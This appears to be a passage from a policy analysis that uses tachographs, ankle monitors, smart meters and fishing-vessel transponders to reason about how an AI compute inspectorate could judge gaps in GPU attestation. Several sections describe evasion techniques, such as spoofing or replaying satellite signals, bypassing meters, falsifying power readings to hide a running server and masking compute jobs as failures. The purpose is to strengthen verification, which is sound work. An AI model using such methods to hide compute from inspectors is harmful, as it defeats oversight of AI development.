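The tachograph compares its motion sensor with a satellite receiver, so a driver who makes the sensor read zero still has to explain why the receiver shows the lorry moving. The comparison pauses on ferries and trains, where the lorry moves without its wheels turning, and it can't work without a satellite position.

A driver might therefore block the satellite signal as well. The tachograph should log a missing-position event after three hours of driving, but it counts those hours itself. If the driver has also made the motion sensor read zero, the tachograph may register no driving and never log the event. An inspectorate can avoid this weakness by timing gaps with its own clock instead of relying on the server's readings.

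A more skilled cheat could record satellite signals while the lorry is parked and replay them on the road, so that both sensors show it as stationary. The second sensor still makes cheating harder, because the driver has to fool both at once and keep the false readings consistent. An operator facing a TPM clock and a sealed power meter would likewise have to fool both, because fooling the clock wouldn't help if the meter still showed the server at full load.

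### What happens when a tachograph breaks

A lorry may keep driving with a broken tachograph, but the haulier must have an approved workshop repair it as soon as circumstances permit. If the lorry can't return to base within a week of the breakdown or its discovery, the haulier must have the tachograph repaired on the way. National authorities can take the lorry off the road if the haulier misses these deadlines.

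In the meantime, the driver must write down the hours the tachograph fails to record and sign the page. Drivers must carry these records for the current day and the previous 56 days, so an officer who stops the lorry weeks later can compare the handwritten hours with other evidence, such as a fuel receipt from a town the driver claimed not to have been in.

Similar rules apply to the seals on the tachograph. If a mechanic has to break one while repairing the lorry, a written statement giving the date, time and reason must stay in the vehicle. An approved workshop then has seven days to check and recalibrate the tachograph and replace the seal.

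These rules combine two of the approaches to missing attestations. The haulier has duties as soon as the tachograph breaks, but the breakdown itself isn't an offence. The European Union forbids falsifying or suppressing the records. It also forbids carrying any device that could do so, so the police don't have to prove when a driver last used it. An AI agreement could copy this ban. Inspectors who found a hidden second power cable in a rack, or equipment that let another machine respond in place of a GPU, then wouldn't have to prove what the operator had computed with it.

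Handwritten records would be less useful for a server than for a lorry. An operator could sign a list of the jobs it ran while attestation was broken, and lying on the list could be an offence, but nobody sees a GPU working the way petrol station staff see a lorry. A lorry also has an odometer. If it rose by 2,400 km during the three days a tachograph was broken, the lorry must have been driven for almost 27 hours even at a steady 90 km/h, whatever the driver wrote down.

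GPUs would benefit from an odometer too. If each GPU kept a signed total of the operations it had performed, the inspectorate could compare the totals before and after a gap to see how much work it had done. A broken network cable wouldn't affect the total, and the inspectorate wouldn't have to rely on the operator's account. Offline licensing would need this kind of count anyway, since each licence covers a set amount of work. The total wouldn't show what the GPU had computed, but an increase equal to three days of full-speed work would be hard to reconcile with an operator's claim that the power supply had failed.

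### From a signal to a roadside check

Newer tachographs can send a short report to police equipment as the lorry drives past. The report includes the latest attempted security breach, the longest power interruption and any conflict between the sensors. Under the regulation, this report must never lead to an automatic fine. Police may use it to decide which lorries to stop, and they can still stop others at random.

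If officers then have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, they can send the lorry to an approved workshop for tests. A manipulation device found there can serve as evidence. Trans.info, a news site for the haulage industry, describes a German case in which officers found a complex device at the roadside. They banned the lorry from the road until it was compliant, and its operator had to pay a €30,000 deposit.

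The regulation also requires the police to delete the remote data within three hours unless it indicates possible manipulation. If it does, they may keep the data until the check, but must then delete it if they find no manipulation. An AI inspectorate could adopt similar limits to reassure operators worried about trade secrets, although it would need to keep simple counts of gaps in attestation for much longer to detect patterns.

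The remote report gives only the longest power interruption, so a driver who cut the power many times for short periods might look harmless from the roadside, even though the tachograph had recorded every cut. An inspectorate that wants a summary should ask for one that includes the number of gaps and their total length.

Officers can still misread a tachograph's data after stopping a lorry, even if automatic fines are banned. Trans.info's *Drivers receive high fines for ‘lack of GNSS signal’* reports a surge of fines in Italy after newer tachographs lost their satellite signal. Officers applied a law meant for broken or manipulated tachographs, under which penalties range from €866 to €3,464 and can include a three-month licence suspension. But Italy's interior ministry had already said in February 2024 that two of the error codes indicated a software anomaly or a temporary problem with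 the satellite signal. The Council of the European Union has also warned of growing interference with satellite signals, mostly from Russia and Belarus.

The article takes the hauliers' side and doesn't say how many of the fined drivers were innocent, but it shows how the labels can confuse people. Hauliers argue that losing the signal isn't a fault. They are right under the technical rules, but only because the rules class a missing position as an event, the category for possible fraud. The drivers needed an officer who understood that an event still has to be checked. The article advises drivers to save the error code, ask a service centre to test the device and attach the ministry's explanation to an appeal.

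### How often police find manipulation

The EU checks lorries on a scale that no AI inspectorate could match. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) counts 3,564,138 vehicles checked at the roadside in 2021 and 2022. Member states must check at least 3% of drivers' working days, and they averaged 4.7%, although six missed the minimum.

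Officers can check so many working days because a roadside stop covers about 16 of them on average. Roadside checks accounted for 53% of the 111.7 million working days checked and involved about 3.7 million drivers. An inspector visiting a data centre should likewise ask about every unresolved gap at the site, not only the one that prompted the visit.

The available figures give only a rough idea of how many drivers tamper with tachographs. During a week of checks in 19 countries organised by ROADPOL, a network of traffic police, officers checked 210,365 lorries and found that about 6% of drivers had broken the rest rules or cheated with their tachographs, according to Trans.info's *Roadpol*. The report doesn't separate the two offences. Spanish police counted them separately in one such campaign, issuing 257 penalties for misusing or manipulating a tachograph, about one for every 100 vehicles,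 and citing 2,961 drivers for breaking the limits on driving and rest, according to *Spain’s Truck-and-Bus Checks Cite 5,706 Drivers After 26,189 Inspections* from the news aggregator Particle.news.

For every Spanish driver penalised over a tachograph, more than 11 had broken the hours rules. Some of the 257 penalised over tachographs may only have used them carelessly, and officers probably missed the best-hidden manipulation.

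None of these figures shows how well the remote signals work. To measure that, police would have to publish how many lorries they stopped because of a signal and in how many of those they confirmed manipulation, along with the same two numbers for lorries stopped at random. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) says that remote detection lets officers choose which vehicles to check, but this is only an improvement if manipulation is more common in the chosen vehicles than average.

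### Ankle monitors and two kinds of false alarm

Courts and probation services use ankle monitors to check where people are. A typical satellite monitor reports its position over the mobile phone network and sends an alert when something goes wrong. Most alerts could have an innocent or a deliberate cause.

| Alert | Innocent cause | Deliberate cause | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strap | A worn or knocked strap | Cutting or stretching it | Someone examines the strap |
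| Battery | An old battery or a power cut at home | Not charging it | A battery test and the charging history |
| No satellite position | The wearer is indoors or among tall buildings | Covering the monitor with foil | A radio beacon in the wearer's home |
| No phone signal | Poor coverage | Jamming or shielding | Stored positions that arrive later |

A false alarm from an ankle monitor can mean two different things. The strap sensor might report a cut when the strap is whole, and a better sensor would help with that. Or the monitor might correctly report that it lost its phone signal while the wearer was asleep at home, and no improvement to the sensor would remove that alert. Missing attestations are mostly like the lost phone signal. The inspectorate is right that nothing arrived, and the hard part is deciding whether the absence matters.

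This makes raw counts of alerts easy to misuse. Suppose 1,000 people wear monitors and each monitor loses contact once a day, so staff receive 30,000 alerts a month. If 30 of those came from people who had gone somewhere forbidden, an auditor could say that 99.9% were false, although every monitor had worked as designed. A useful audit would record what each alert reported, whether that was true and whether the wearer had broken a rule. The same three questions apply to attestation gaps.

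A monitoring centre can discard many harmless alerts by waiting for contact to resume. If losses of contact last 10 minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, only about 5% last more than half an hour. But half an hour is a long head start for someone who has cut off an ankle monitor to approach a victim. Eight GPUs do only four GPU-hours of work in that time, so the harm from a gap builds up slowly and an AI inspectorate can wait longer.

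If an ankle monitor's signal is still missing after a wait, staff might phone the wearer, ask them to step outside or charge the monitor, and then send an officer. If staff skip these steps and a court treats the lost signal as a breach, the wearer could go to jail because of bad phone coverage. They may have no way to prove the cause, because the monitor's technical records are usually held by the company that supplies it.

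This weakens the case for always putting the burden of proof on the monitored party. The argument depends on that party having the evidence, so it works less well for a small company that rents servers in someone else's building and can't see the power or network records. An agreement should put the duty to explain a gap on whoever holds the evidence, which here would be the building's owner.

Satellite monitors also often store positions while they have no phone signal and send them later. If the stored positions show the wearer at home, that resolves the alert. If the monitor had power throughout but stored no positions, staff have more reason to ask questions. This is another reason for AI servers to keep longer local records.

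### Smart meters and the meter upstream

A customer who wants to steal electricity can open the meter, hold a strong magnet against it or run a wire around it. Smart meters can send a tamper flag when someone opens the cover or when they detect a magnetic field. These flags also have innocent causes, such as an electrician's visit. A wire that bypasses the meter may not raise a flag, because the meter still works but measures only part of the electricity.

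Utilities can catch a bypass by comparing the customers' meters with another meter upstream, on the cable (the feeder) or transformer that supplies the whole street:

unaccounted energy = feeder reading − sum of customers' readings − expected losses in the wires

Suppose the feeder meter records 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a day, the meters in 50 homes record a total of 900, and the wires should lose about 40. That leaves about 60 kilowatt-hours unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, a faulty meter or a home listed on the wrong street in the utility's records. The calculation doesn't show which home is responsible, so someone has to inspect them, perhaps starting with one whose recorded use fell suddenly.

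A similar calculation would be useful in a data centre. An inspectorate could meter servers in groups of 50, as a compromise between one meter for the whole building and one on every rack. A 100,000-GPU cluster would need 250 meters. Suppose 49 servers in a group report using 9 kilowatts each, or 441 in total, and equipment such as switches uses another 9. If the group's meter reads 460 kilowatts, 10 kilowatts are unaccounted for, which is about what the fiftieth server, supposedly dead, would draw at full load.

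If the operator could make each of the other 49 servers overstate its power use by about 0.2 kilowatts, the missing 10 kilowatts would no longer show up in the comparison. Someone stealing electricity on a street would struggle to do this, because the neighbours would have to pay for the extra electricity. But in a data centre one operator controls all 50 servers, so the comparison needs power readings that the operator can't alter.

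Some smart meters store enough energy to send one last message when the power fails. Utilities call this a "last gasp" and use it to locate power cuts. A server could do the same with a small battery and a signed message. If the message arrived, the inspectorate would know that the server had lost power without waiting for it to come back and report its TPM clock. An operator that had only unplugged a network cable couldn't produce a genuine message, but an honest operator couldn't send one either if the power cut had also shut down its network switches.

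#### Simulated theft and real theft

Researchers need examples to train software to recognise electricity theft, but confirmed thefts are scarce. They often make examples by altering readings from customers presumed to be honest, for instance by halving every reading or setting the evening ones to zero. Having the software pick out the altered readings is a fair test of whether it can recognise those particular changes, but real thieves may behave differently.

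The base-rate problem applies here too. If the software flags 95% of simulated thieves and 5% of honest customers, and the 1% of real customers who steal behave exactly like the simulated thieves, inspectors will find theft at about 16% of the premises it flags. If the software catches only half of the real thieves, the figure falls to about 9%. Both figures also assume that the customers presumed honest really were.

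Field inspections provide better evidence because someone opens the meter and looks. But a utility also has to inspect some unflagged premises at random to estimate how many thieves the software missed. It should record findings of deliberate theft and faulty meters separately, since the missing electricity looks the same in both cases.

### Fishing vessels that go dark

Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity and position so that other ships can avoid it. Satellites also pick up the broadcasts, so researchers can follow fishing vessels far from land. A captain who wants privacy can switch the transponder off.

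A vessel that disappears from the data may also have done nothing at all. There may have been no satellite overhead, or too many ships broadcasting at once. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to separate these gaps from deliberate ones in data for 2017 to 2019. They first discarded the gaps that they had least confidence in classifying, by keeping only those that met three conditions:

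- The gap began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded waters and from the area where reception passes from land stations to satellites.
- It lasted at least 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much over shorter periods.
- It occurred where satellites normally received more than 10 positions a day from each vessel.

They then looked at the vessel's own signal just before it disappeared. If satellites had received at least 14 positions in the previous 12 hours, reception was evidently good, and the model classified the gap as suspected disabling. Welch and colleagues chose this threshold by testing various rules against a labelled set of disabling events from exactEarth, a satellite company other than the two that supplied the main data.

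The final rule had a precision of 0.86, which means that 86% of the gaps it flagged in the test were labelled as disabling. It wrongly flagged 3.72% of the other gaps. The paper summarises performance with an F0.5 score of 0.739, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of real disabling events that the rule finds, and gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

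Putting in 0.739 and 0.86 gives a recall of about 0.47, so the rule missed roughly half of the labelled disabling events. That was reasonable for a study designed to give confidence in the events it counted, but an inspectorate would be less comfortable missing so many.

In the full data, the rule flagged 55,368 gaps by 5,269 vessels. These gaps hid 6.0% of the fleet's time at sea if very long gaps count in full, or 3.2% if they count only up to two weeks. The average gap lasted 3.7 days on the first count and 1.8 days on the second, and the eight-GPU server's three-day gap falls between the two. If the rule is as precise on the full data as it was in the test, about 7,750 of the flagged gaps were not deliberate.

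#### What the error rates would mean for chips

The 86% precision depends on how common disabling was in the test set. The three published figures imply that about a third of the labelled gaps were deliberate. They also give a likelihood ratio of about 13 (0.47 divided by 0.0372), which the next table applies to places where deliberate gaps are rarer.

| Share of gaps that are deliberate | Chance that a flagged gap is deliberate |
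|---|---|
| 1 in 3, as in the test | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | about 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% |

The bottom row is the share assumed earlier for attestation gaps. A rule this accurate, applied to the 13,500 gaps a year at a 100,000-GPU operator, would correctly flag about 6 evasions and wrongly flag about 500 faults.

Disabling is clearly much more common at sea than 1 in 1,000. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes 11% to 16% of unseen fishing activity in that region to deliberate disabling, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. These percentages are shares of activity, not of gaps, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table. But they suggest that even in a fleet where vessels routinely switch off their transponders, most of the silence has innocent causes.

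A larger problem is that the rule itself wouldn't work on chips. At sea, the main innocent cause of lost signals is bad reception, which leaves traces in the vessel's earlier signals and in those of nearby ships, so a strong signal that suddenly stops is suspicious. But a server with a failing power supply can attest perfectly until the second it dies, so a sudden stop is what a genuine fault looks like. For the same reason, a ship's transponder that broke might meet every test for deliberate disabling.

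The method might still work for one type of gap, the kind an operator blames on a bad network connection. The inspectorate can check whether reports from that server were already arriving late and whether neighbouring servers had trouble too.

#### Deliberate isn't always illegal

A captain may have a good reason to switch off a transponder. Welch and colleagues found that disabling by vessels fishing for tuna with large nets was concentrated in areas with pirates. Near Alaska, US trawlers often switched off their transponders even though the authorities could still follow them through a separate government system. The crews probably didn't want competitors to find their best fishing grounds.

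The rules on switching off transponders also vary by region, vessel size and country of registration, so Welch and colleagues couldn't say which of the 55,368 events were illegal. Location offered some clues, since disabling was more common near refrigerated cargo ships, which may take on illegally caught fish, and just outside the waters that foreign countries control. The fishing vessel *Oyang 77* disabled its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally.

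In another case, a crew switched off the ship's transponder but left another one broadcasting on its fishing gear. The second device showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship during the gap in the ship's signal, and the country where the vessel was registered confirmed that it had transferred its catch. The transfer was authorised. Without the second device, the gap near a cargo ship might have looked like strong evidence of a crime.

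Outside records can also help when there is no second device. The northeast Pacific study compared the places where vessels had stopped transmitting in waters with sharks against the shark catches that fleets reported. In seven areas there was a lot of hidden fishing among sharks but few reported catches. This mismatch suggests where to send an inspector, though it doesn't show that any particular crew lied. An AI inspectorate could similarly compare an operator's servers that have stopped sending attestations with its purchases of electricity and spare parts.

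The Alaskan trawlers suggest a way to reduce deliberate gaps that aren't meant to evade inspectors. Their crews could hide from competitors while remaining visible to the government, because competitors can't receive the government's signal and crews can't legally switch it off. An AI company might similarly interrupt its attestations to hide the size of a training run from rivals. If the inspectorate alone could read the attestations, the company would have less reason to do this, and a deliberate gap would be better evidence of evasion.

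### What AI inspectors can and can't copy

The four systems differ in what survives a period of silence and in who can go and look afterwards.

| System | Record of the silent period | Independent check | Where someone can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tachograph | Kept in the lorry unless the power or sensor fails | Satellite position | On any public road |
| Ankle monitor | Often kept if only the phone signal fails | Home beacon | At the wearer's home |
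| Smart meter | Usually kept in the meter | Feeder meter | At the customer's premises |
| Ship transponder | None if nobody receives the broadcast | Government tracking, patrols | At sea or in port |
| AI server with Fleet Intelligence | About 24 hours of readings | Sealed power meter, if anyone installed one | In the data centre, if the state agrees |

A second sensor is the easiest feature to copy, as long as the operator can't control both sensors. Sealed meters on groups of servers would meet that condition better than another program on the same server. A duty to report, like a driver's duty to write down hours the tachograph didn't record, is also easy to copy.

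Physical inspection is harder to copy for AI chips because data centres stay in one place. A lorry has to use public roads, often in several countries, and police in any of them can stop it. A fishing vessel eventually has to land its catch. But inspectors have to go to a data centre, and the state it is in can refuse them entry.

A state also has much more control over its sites than a driver has over a lorry. A driver can't alter the satellites, the police records or the workshop's tests, and usually can't persuade anyone else to, whereas a state could instruct the electricity company, the network provider and the repair firm to support the same false account. Even tachograph rules allow for dishonest workshops, by requiring EU countries to tell each other about infringements by their workshops.

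People working on these systems could also learn from confirmed cases of evasion. Police have found manipulation devices in lorries, utilities have found bypassed meters, and Welch and colleagues worked from labelled examples of disabled transponders. Nobody has a collection of confirmed attestation evasions, because no inspectorate exists to confirm them. A classifier for gaps in AI chip attestations would therefore have no confirmed evasions to train on, and its developers couldn't measure how many it missed.

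Researchers could partly fill this gap with an exercise on a working cluster. One team would hide real computing jobs behind claimed failures, using any method it liked, while ordinary faults continued to occur. Another team would try to find the hidden jobs without knowing how many there were. This would be a harder test than altering log files by formula, because the first team could adapt to what the second team looked for. The evasion would still be simulated, by people with less time, money and motivation than a state would have.
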